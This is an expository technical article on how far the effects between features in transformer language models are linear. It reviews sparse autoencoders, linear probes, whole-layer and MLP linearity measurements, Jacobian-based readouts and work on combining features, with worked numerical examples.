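# How linear are the interactions between features across transformer layers?

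## Features, layers and what "linear" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates a set of internal vectors by adding to them. Interpretability researchers try to explain what the layers compute, usually in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the internal vectors that represents a concept or property, such as "this text is in French", and its activation is a number for how strongly it is present. An explanation of an output lists the features active in early layers and how much each one raised or lowered the activations of later features.

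Most tools that produce such explanations treat these effects as linear. If an effect is linear, doubling an early feature's activation doubles its contribution to a later feature, and the contributions of different features add up. If every effect were linear, one number per pair of features would describe the whole computation on any text, but the stack of layers would also be equivalent to a single matrix, which could not do what a language model does. The open question is which effects are close to linear, and over what range of inputs.

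### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then has two components, attention followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each component computes a new vector at every token position and adds it to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. In the notation of a recent survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

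$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP components so far.

This sum is exact. Each component also takes its input from the stream through one matrix and returns its output through another. Multiplying the output matrix of layer 3 by the input matrix of layer 20 gives a fixed matrix for the direct effect of the earlier layer on the later one, however many layers lie between. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of such products virtual weights. They hold up to a rescaling from normalisation.

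Attention is the component that moves information between token positions. An attention layer contains several parallel heads, each with two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit compares positions and assigns each earlier position a weight. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from those positions. The copying is linear, but the weights are computed nonlinearly.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, then applies a fixed function, called an activation function, to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. The simplest activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many newer models use a gated version, which multiplies two such lists entry by entry.

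Before each component takes its input, normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size, so that the numbers stay in a steady range from layer to layer.

### Features as directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual statement of the idea. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ and an activation $x_i$, and the model's internal vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ over the features present. A well-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) notes that the feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical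 form by describing itself as the bridge.

A model can store more features than its vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so reading one feature picks up some interference from others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The model stores the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so it holds only $h = f_1 - f_2$. If the features are rarely active together, $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, almost perfectly. The best linear reading recovers only half of the variance. So a model can store features by addition and still need a nonlinear step to recover them accurately.

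Researchers seldom know a model's features in advance, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to look for them. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the notation of Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

$$s = \phi(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}s + b^{\text{dec}}$$

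where $x$ is the model's vector, $s$ the list of feature activations, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, and $\phi$ a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most of $s$ at zero. The reconstruction is linear in the feature activations (plus a constant), but the activations are not linear in $x$, because of $\phi$.

To build a linear probe, a researcher chooses a property, collects labelled examples, and trains a linear classifier to read the property from the model's activations. The result depends heavily on which property the researcher chooses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white stones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your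 stone" reached 99% in a middle layer. A researcher who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

### Three claims about linearity

Interpretability papers often cite the "linear representation hypothesis" to justify linear tools. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that they do not mean the same thing by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise describes a family of hypotheses. For effects between features, it helps to separate the following claims:

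- Concepts are directions. The model represents a concept by a fixed direction, scaled by how strongly the concept is present.
- Effects are linear on all inputs. A later feature's activation is one fixed weighted sum of earlier activations, plus a constant, whatever the text.
- Effects are linear on one prompt. For a given text, some weighted sum gives the later feature's activation, but another text may need different weights.

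The strong version of the claim about directions is that it holds for every feature, and the weak version is that it holds for some. Probes and experiments like the one with the bridge provide plenty of support for the weak version. The strong version has counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles. Barez and colleagues conclude that linear representation is a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

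Concepts can be directions and still affect each other nonlinearly. Elhage and colleagues (2022) thought features were "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input" and claimed linearity only for the step from features to activation vectors. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) similarly defines a feature as an often highly nonlinear pattern in the input, then assumes that the layer encodes it as a direction. An MLP can compute a complicated function of earlier features and add the result to the residual stream along a single direction. A probe would find that direction but provide little evidence about how the MLP computed the result.

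Linearity on one prompt is much easier to get, because researchers can run the model once, record the nonlinear quantities and freeze them at those values. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that fixing the attention weights in an attention-only model makes its output a linear function of the tokens. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extended this to complete models, including members of the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, by freezing the attention weights, the divisor in normalisation and the nonlinear factor in the activation function. The resulting matrices reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. But the match holds only at that exact input, not at nearby ones, and every new text needs new matrices.

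A linear map can exactly match a strongly nonlinear function at a particular input, as $x^2$ shows. If we write $x^2$ as $x \times x$ and freeze one factor at 3, we get the linear map $3x$. This gives the correct value, 9, at $x = 3$, but at $x = 4$ it gives 12 instead of 16. Its slope is wrong even at $x = 3$, where $3x$ has slope 3 and $x^2$ has slope 6.

The true slopes are in a different object, the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries measure how much each output changes per small change in each input. The Jacobian predicts the effect of small changes, but multiplying it by the input need not give back the output (here it would give 18). A report that a model is "linear on this prompt" may rest on either object, so it may be about reproducing the output or about predicting the effect of small changes.

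Some tools freeze parts of the model by design. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) holds attention weights and normalisation divisors constant and replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a wide and sparse substitute. A feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold is applied, is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. The paper compares the result to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate further away.

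### Two tests, and where a transformer fails them

A function $f$ is linear if it passes two tests. Proportional scaling requires $f(cx) = c\,f(x)$, so doubling the input doubles the output. Additivity requires $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$, so the effect of two inputs together is the sum of their separate effects. If the output includes a fixed constant, the tests still work when applied to changes from a baseline. When additivity fails, the joint effect is the combined effect minus the sum of the separate effects.

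In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah applied the same tests to representations, calling them "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". He said that the 2022 definition had conflated features being one-dimensional with features behaving linearly. A circle for the days of the week takes up two dimensions, but the model can still add it to other features and scale it up or down. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but a failure of addition or scaling would be much more serious.

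In the transformer itself, the MLP's activation function fails additivity. $\text{ReLU}(2) + \text{ReLU}(-1)$ is 2, while $\text{ReLU}(2 - 1)$ is 1. (ReLU does pass the scaling test for positive multipliers, so it is easy to miss the problem by only turning features up.)

Attention is nonlinear in three places. The score for a pair of positions is a product of two quantities that both come from the residual stream, so doubling both quadruples the score. The softmax function then converts the scores into weights that sum to one, so raising the weight on one position lowers the others. Finally, the head multiplies these weights by the content it copies, which also depends on the residual stream.

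Normalisation fails scaling because doubling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged rather than doubling it. It also links otherwise unrelated features. A large new feature increases the size of the vector, and dividing the vector by its size then shrinks all the other features.

Another source of nonlinearity is the researchers' tools rather than the model, because the features of SAEs and transcoders have thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.4 gives an activation of zero, but doubling the pre-activation to 0.8 gives an activation of 0.8. Freezing attention and normalisation doesn't remove these thresholds, which is why Ameisen and colleagues claim linearity only for pre-activations.

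### A worked example: AND

Suppose feature $a$ stands for "this text is Python code" and feature $b$ for "this text contains an error". Both are binary: 1 if present, 0 if not. A later feature, for "error in Python code", should be on only when both are. One ReLU is enough to compute it:

$$f(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

| $a$ | $b$ | Pre-activation, $a + b - 1$ | Later feature |
|---|---|---|---|
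| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Additivity fails because, starting from zero, neither $a$ nor $b$ contributes anything alone, but together they contribute 1. The later feature is therefore entirely a joint effect. Scaling also fails if the activations can take other values. Doubling both from 1 to 2 raises the later feature from 1 to 3, and halving both to 0.5 reduces it to 0.

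But when $a + b$ is above 1, the function is $a + b - 1$, which has a constant slope of 1 in each input. An analyst who looked only at prompts in that region would find a perfectly linear relationship, with equal weights on $a$ and $b$. On a prompt with neither feature present, both slopes are zero, and the same analyst would find no connection. Both findings are correct for their prompts, but neither shows that the later feature needs both inputs.

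Functions like this are a plausible building block for much larger computations. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) models a network as a sequence of layers in which each feature is a function of some of the previous layer's features. In one of its examples, one layer computes ANDs of pairs of features and the next computes an OR over the results.

### Measuring linearity

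A common measure is the variance explained by a fitted map. Researchers record earlier and later activations on many texts, fit the linear map that best predicts the later ones, and compute

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(y - \hat{y})^2]}{\text{Var}[y]}$$

where $y$ is the true value and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

The share of variance that a linear fit explains depends on the data as well as the function, as the AND feature shows. If $a$ and $b$ are each present half the time, independently, the best linear fit is $a/2 + b/2 - 1/4$, and it explains two-thirds of the variance, even though the feature is purely a joint effect. If each is present a tenth of the time, the best fit explains only 18%. Lee and colleagues give a real example of this kind of dependence from GloVe, an older system for turning words into vectors.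 Vector arithmetic of the "king is to queen as man is to woman" sort solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. They argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset.

Researchers can also replace the original component with the linear map and measure how much the model's loss, the penalty for poor next-token predictions, increases. Farnik and colleagues use this check on SAEs, replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions. Unlike $R^2$, this check weights errors by how much they affect the output. But the loss is usually averaged over a lot of text, so a map can fail completely on some rare kind of text and barely change the average.

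The most direct test of linearity compares slopes with the effects of large changes. A slope describes only small changes, and a large one may have a different effect if it crosses a threshold. To make a large change, researchers may switch a feature off (ablation) or replace its activation with a value from another text (patching). Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from feature activations on one side of an MLP, where the median activation was 2.5, and compared the resulting change in features on the other side with the change predicted from the Jacobian. For most pairs of features, the two agreed closely.

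This test usually changes one feature at a time, so it can miss joint effects. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the slopes correctly predict that switching off either one lowers the later AND feature by 1, so the feature looks perfectly linear. But when both are switched off together, the slopes predict a fall of 2, and the feature falls by only 1.

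## Linear maps fitted between whole layers

The simplest way to measure linearity in a transformer is to ignore features and fit a single matrix that maps each token's residual-stream vector before a layer to its vector after that layer. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) did this for models in the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families and found an almost perfect fit between consecutive layers.

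They put the vectors from before the layer in the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from after it in $Y$. They then subtracted the average vector from each and divided each matrix by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ are the results, the linearity score is

$$1 - \min_A \|\tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y}\|^2$$

where $A$ can be any square matrix. This is the $R^2$ of the best linear fit, pooled over all dimensions of the stream. Every model they tested scored close to 1, and the paper's headline figure is 0.99.

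### Why the score is so high

A layer adds an update to the stream and leaves the rest in place, so $Y$ is $X$ plus the updates. A fitted matrix can get most of $Y$ right by copying $X$. Suppose each update is a tenth of the length of the stream and no linear map can predict any part of it. If the stream has squared length 1, the update has squared length 0.01. The two are uncorrelated, so the new stream has an average squared length of 1.01. The best matrix copies $X$ and misses the whole update, which gives a score of

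$$1 - \frac{0.01}{1.01} \approx 0.99$$

A perfectly linear update would score 1. With updates of this size, the whole range from no linearity to perfect linearity falls within the top hundredth of the scale.

Razzhigaev and colleagues gave part of this explanation themselves. They found that the updates were short compared with the stream, and that the score dropped significantly when they subtracted the earlier vectors and predicted only the updates. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the score to models that take both text and images, and includes a version without the carried-over stream.

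Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, measured the updates alone in Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model from 2023. A linear map explained 17% of the update in the first layer, 45% in the sixth, 58% in the sixteenth and 93% in the last. These numbers may be too high, because Salfati fitted maps with 4,096 inputs to only 8,192 tokens. With so little data, ordinary least squares would appear to explain about half the variance of pure noise on the tokens used for the fit. (Salfati used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so reduces this effect.)

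Earlier work on BERT, a 2018 Google model, fitted only the MLPs, which left out the carried-over stream. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) used almost 900,000 tokens and found that the best linear map left 30–60% of the variance in an MLP's output unexplained, depending on the layer. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) found a wider range within GPT-2, from 0.4% to 78%.

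Another problem is that the score weights each direction in the stream by its variance. Salfati found that two of the 768 directions in GPT-2 carried 90% of the variance after the fourth layer, so a linear fit could score well there by getting those two right. To see whether the others mattered, Salfati kept only the eight directions with the most variance, about 95% of the total, in a run of middle layers. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, with about 99.9% of the variance, still roughly tripled it, to 145. An error of about 0.1% of the variance can therefore make a model's predictions much worse.

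Small errors also add up over many layers. Suppose each of 32 layers adds an update like the one in the example, and each update is unrelated to anything earlier in the stream. Each layer alone scores 0.99, but the score from the start of the stack to the end is $1/1.01^{32}$, or about 0.73.

When Salfati replaced the last layer of Mistral 7B with a matrix, perplexity rose by only 1.71. But replacing five layers one after another raised it by 151, and the $R^2$ of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Errors accumulated in the residual stream, and each replacement also changed the vectors that later layers received, which made the next linear fit less accurate.

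### Training and rare tokens

Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the average linearity score gradually fell during pretraining in all the models they examined. It rose during fine-tuning on specific tasks, in all 28 combinations of model and task that they tried.

These trends are hard to compare because the pretraining scores include the carried-over stream and the fine-tuning scores don't. A fall in the pretraining score may only mean that the updates got longer. In the example above, doubling the update to a fifth of the stream's length would lower the score from 0.99 to 0.96 without changing how linear the updates are. The fine-tuning scores are better evidence about the updates, but their increases ranged from 0.004, for GPT-2 on a small inference task, to 0.38, for OPT-1.3B on yes/no questions about a passage.

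In a further experiment that separates similarity between layers from linearity, the researchers trained small models with an extra penalty that pushed the vectors of consecutive layers to point in similar directions. The updates became less linear, and the larger model's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The researchers suggest that the model made up for the lost variety between layers with more nonlinear processing, though they didn't test this.

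The linearity score averages errors over tokens, so it can hide rare failures. If the error were as large as the residual stream vector itself on one token in a thousand and zero on the rest, the score would still be about 0.999. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the errors of the linear fit had a long tail, meaning that the fit was good for most tokens and very bad for a few. Razzhigaev and colleagues hypothesise that rare features on these tokens have a large influence on the model's behaviour. The error distribution supports the existence of the failures, but not this hypothesis.

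### Decoding facts with one linear map

A linear map may do better if it only has to cover one kind of text. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried this with facts. In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is "plays the instrument", and the model should predict "trumpet". The researchers took the vector $s$ at the last token of the subject's name, in an intermediate layer, and the final-layer vector $o$ from which the model predicts the answer. They then looked for one map per relation that would work for every subject:

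$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

$W$ is the average of the Jacobians for eight example subjects. The constant vector $b$ is also an average over the examples, and $\beta$ is a single number that makes the map steeper.

The researchers tested 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, a model from 2021, and only on facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map's top token matched the model's for more than half of the subjects. For some others, the map almost always failed. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of these answers. The map did worst mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

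Even where the map worked, it approximated only the later part of the computation. It did badly when the researchers applied it to the subject's starting vector instead of its vector from an intermediate layer. Early layers first add facts about Miles Davis to the residual stream, and a linear map can then extract one of those facts.

The map also differs from a plain first-order approximation. The averaged slopes were too shallow, so the researchers multiplied them by a constant $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J. They attribute this to normalisation, which stops changes in a vector's size from reaching the output. If the model were linear over these subjects, the slopes would need no correction.

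Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map in reverse to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". They then made the change and let the model continue. For almost all relations, such edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model's own answers. An edit only needs to push the model towards the intended token, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of linearity than a successful prediction.

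A more recent study suggests that the differences between relations depend largely on the subject's vector. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the experiment on OLMo-3-7B, a model from 2025. The map matched the model on 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. (They chose the layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects they scored, so these figures may be slightly too high.)

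They then built a second readout without using any information about the relation, by averaging Jacobians on the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" over other subjects of the same type. Across 28 relations, the relation's own linear map tended to do better when this readout ranked the model's answer higher (rank correlation 0.74). On this account, a linear map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector before the prompt specifies the relation.

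Some good scores came from answers that were easy to guess. The comparison uses only the first token of the answer, and when OLMo named people's universities, that token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always gave "University" would have matched the model on most of them. The relation between a first name and its gender has only two answers, so a map can do well with little information about the name.

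Linear maps also approximate the effects of some changes that researchers make to a model's activations. A task vector, when added to the residual stream, makes the model perform a task without any examples in the prompt. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) reports that one linear map almost fully captured how task vectors added at different layers changed the final layer. Like the maps for facts, this one covers a narrow set of inputs, so it may not work for other changes.

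### One matrix for all text

The Jacobian lens uses a single matrix for the effect of a layer on the output, whatever the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find words that a model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

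$J_\ell$ is the Jacobian from the stream at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ to the final-layer stream at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged over all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ takes the place of all the remaining layers, and the model's usual output step turns the result into a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

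Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the way it uses the concept in that context. Averaging keeps the general tendency and discards much of the context-specific use. The lens can therefore produce informative words without predicting the final vector accurately. In roughly the first third of the model, the words were mostly uninterpretable. The researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete.

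*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the average Jacobian with the best linear fit. By Stein's lemma, the two are equal if the activations follow a normal distribution, but otherwise they can differ. Even when they are equal, the function may be far from linear. For example, if $x$ is normally distributed around zero, the average slope of $x^2$ is zero and the best linear fit is flat, so the two agree even though the fit explains none of the variance.

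Yan and colleagues therefore distinguish two sources of error. One is the gap between the average Jacobian and the best linear fit, and the other is the curvature that no linear map can reproduce. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger for layers further from the output. Yan and colleagues suggest that this explains the poor readouts in early layers.

### An exact matrix for one text

A matrix can reproduce the output exactly if it only has to work for one text. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the published version of the work on frozen models described earlier, writes every operation in the model as $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. With each $A$ frozen at its value for a particular text $x^*$, the complete model becomes

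$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*$$

with one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token $i$. In double-precision arithmetic, the relative error was below $10^{-13}$, so essentially only rounding error remained.

This precision isn't evidence that the model is linear, because even a nonlinear function has an exact matrix for any single nonzero input. If the function maps $x$ to $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$ does too. In a linear function the same matrix works for all inputs, but Golden's matrices change with every text.

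Golden's matrices are still more informative than an arbitrary matrix that produces the same output, because they come from the model's weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' strongest output directions in later layers corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Golden".

Golden calls the models "pointwise linear" rather than piecewise linear. In a piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network, the same map holds throughout a region of inputs. Many newer models use smooth functions like Swish, which multiplies $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that changes continuously with $x$. At $x = -2$ this factor is about 0.12, so freezing it gives the map $0.12x$. The true slope there is about −0.09. The frozen map also had the wrong slope in the earlier $x^2$ example, but here the slope has the wrong sign as well.

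An experiment Golden designed to steer Qwen 3 8B also tests, in effect, whether a matrix from one prompt works on another. Golden took the matrix for an intermediate layer from a phrase like "The Golden Gate", applied it to the prompt "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into that layer's normal output. The model then wrote about a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge, which it hadn't done without the intervention. If the computation up to that layer were linear, the borrowed matrix would have produced the layer's normal output, and mixing it in would have changed nothing.

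## Feature effects through the MLP

Scores for whole layers combine the effects of attention and the MLP, and they don't show which features affect each other. The MLP is easier to study on its own because it processes each token position separately, so researchers can trace a feature's effect through it.

### From one feature to many neurons and back

When the activation of input feature $j$ rises slightly, the MLP's input vector moves along that feature's direction, $d_j$. The first weight matrix, $W_1$, turns this movement into a change in the pre-activation of each hidden neuron. A feature's direction usually overlaps a little with the weights of many neurons, so one feature affects many of them.

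Each neuron then passes its new value through the activation function, which multiplies a small change by the function's slope at that point. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. GPT-2 and the Pythia models use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU whose slope changes gradually around zero. Finally, the second matrix, $W_2$, adds up the neurons' changes, and an SAE on the output side reads feature $i$ from the result with its encoder direction, $e_i$. Farnik and colleagues combine these steps into a formula for the slope between two active features:

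$$J_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} (e_i W_2)_\ell \; \phi'(z_\ell) \; (W_1 d_j)_\ell$$

The sum is over neurons, $z_\ell$ is the pre-activation of neuron $\ell$, and $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. The first and last factors are fixed weights, so only the middle factor depends on the text.

Which neurons are on can greatly change one feature's effect on another. Suppose feature $j$ raises three ReLU neurons by 1, 1 and 2 per unit, and those neurons contribute to feature $i$ with weights 0.5, −0.5 and 0.25. If all three neurons are on, the slope of feature $i$ with respect to feature $j$ is $0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5$. If only the second neuron is off, the slope is 1, and if only the second is on, it is −0.5. The connection between the same two features can therefore be positive on one text and negative on another.

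Other features determine which neurons are on, and this is how joint effects arise. For a smooth activation function, small increases $\delta_j$ and $\delta_k$ in two input features have a joint effect of about

$$\delta_j \delta_k \sum_{\ell} (e_i W_2)_\ell \; \phi''(z_\ell) \; (W_1 d_j)_\ell \, (W_1 d_k)_\ell$$

where $\phi''$ is the curvature of the activation function. A neuron contributes to this sum only if both features reach it and it is near the bend in its activation function. GELU is almost straight for neurons that are firmly on or firmly off. An MLP could therefore be close to linear in its features if few neurons were near the bend, or if most pairs of features affected different neurons.

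### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik and colleagues measured these slopes in three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output. Each SAE kept only its 32 largest feature activations per token and set the rest to zero, so they had to compute $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ slopes per token instead of about a billion.

With ordinary SAEs, each output feature depends on many input features. To simplify these connections, Jacobian SAEs are trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the slopes of output features with respect to input features. Far fewer slopes were large, reconstruction was only slightly worse, and the features were about as interpretable on an automatic test. The slopes were also sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that they reflect something the models learned.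 In one strongly connected pair, both features were active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before "'t".

To test whether the slopes also describe larger changes, the researchers picked random pairs of active features. They varied the input feature from 0 to 5 (or to its actual value plus 1, if that was higher), kept all the other input features fixed, and recorded the output feature's value. Of the 10,000 relations, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight above it, often with a jump at the threshold. The other 2% fit neither pattern, but most had slopes that changed slowly.

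Subtracting 1 from the input feature changed the output feature by an amount whose size the slope predicted almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs in one layer of Pythia-410m. In most of the remaining pairs, the input feature was just above a jump, so subtracting 1 turned the output feature off even though the slope was close to zero. An analyst who ranked connections by slope would have discarded these pairs.

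The jumps come from the output SAE, which sets a feature to zero as soon as it drops out of the top 32. Everything else in the chain is continuous, so part of the measured nonlinearity comes from the SAE rather than the MLP.

Part of the measured linearity comes from the tool. The share of straight lines was noticeably lower with ordinary SAEs, so the penalty on slopes made the relations more linear as well as sparser. Flat lines also count as straight, and the training pushes most slopes towards zero, so some of the 88% are probably pairs in which the input feature has almost no effect on the output feature.

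### Why varying one feature at a time is not enough

A more serious limitation is that the other features stay fixed. For example, the function $f(x, y) = xy$ is a straight line in $x$ when $y$ is fixed, and in $y$ when $x$ is fixed. A test that varied one input at a time would classify every relation as linear, and the slopes would perfectly predict changes of any size.

But at $x = y = 1$, the function equals 1. Increasing either $x$ or $y$ alone to 2 adds 1. Increasing both to 2 gives 4, which adds 3, or 1 more than the sum of the separate effects. This extra 1 is a joint effect, which tests that vary only one feature at a time cannot detect.

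The test on Pythia therefore supports the conclusion that, near a given text, most relations between one input feature and one output feature are linear if nothing else changes. It does not show whether the effects of several features add together, or whether the same slope holds on another text.

If an output depends on the product $xy$ of two features, its slope in $x$ is $y$, which varies across texts. Farnik and colleagues report statistics that allow a rough check of how much slopes vary. In a layer of Pythia-70m, the median pair of features had an average absolute slope of 0.0087, and the median standard deviation of a pair's slope across tokens was 0.0022, about a quarter as large. In a layer of Pythia-410m, the two medians were 0.00068 and 0.00026, a ratio of nearly two-fifths. These estimates are imprecise because half of the pairs were active together on only a handful of tokens.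 Still, they show that a single fixed matrix wouldn't describe the connections on all texts, even with SAEs whose training favours linearity.

### Changing several features at once

Changing several features at once directly tests for joint effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, did this in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one token position, removed a random subset of them, and let the rest of the model run. They then scored a simple behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

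They repeated this for 384 subsets, then fitted an additive model on 256 of them and tested its predictions on the other 128. The additive model gives each feature one fixed effect and sums the effects of the features present. It left some of the variance unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but often not much. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was about 2%.

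The effects of SAE features were also closer to additive than those of arbitrary directions. When the same total contribution was divided among 16 other directions in the same space, the additive model for verb agreement in Mistral-7B left 12% unexplained. The additive model fit SAE features better in all 18 such comparisons. This supports using features as units, though it doesn't show that their effects are exactly additive.

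Joint effects were much larger when the researchers added features to steer a model. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Adding up the separate effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, so testing each direction separately would have given a poor idea of what the combinations would do. Adding a term for each pair of directions still left 39% unexplained.

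The size of the change also seems to matter. In the removal experiments, taking away only half of each feature's contribution made the effects closer to additive in eight of nine settings.

These experiments measure effects on the model's final behaviour, which also depend on attention, normalisation and all the later MLPs. They show that joint effects between features exist in these models and can be large, but not how much of them arises in a single MLP.

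### Replacing an MLP with a matrix

Another approach ignores features and measures how much worse the model gets without the MLP's nonlinearity. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, recorded an MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted the matrix (plus a constant) that best predicted the outputs from the inputs, and replaced the MLP with it. The table gives the increase in perplexity from replacing the MLP in one layer at a time. Layers are numbered from 0.

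| Model | Layers tested | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.4% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 118% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 29% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 32% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513% (layer 0) |

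The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out layer 0, where Balogh describes the effect as catastrophic. In most models, replacing the middle layers had little effect, while replacing one or two layers, often near the start or end, had a much larger effect. Some of the increases may also be too high, because 10,000 tokens isn't much data for fitting a matrix with up to 2,560 inputs.

A small increase in perplexity doesn't prove that the MLP is nearly linear. As with the whole-layer scores, the MLP's output may be short compared with the residual stream, so even a bad approximation would barely affect perplexity. A useful baseline would be the increase in perplexity from deleting the MLP. If deleting it raises perplexity by 3% and replacing it with the matrix raises perplexity by 2%, the matrix has recovered only a third of what the MLP contributes.

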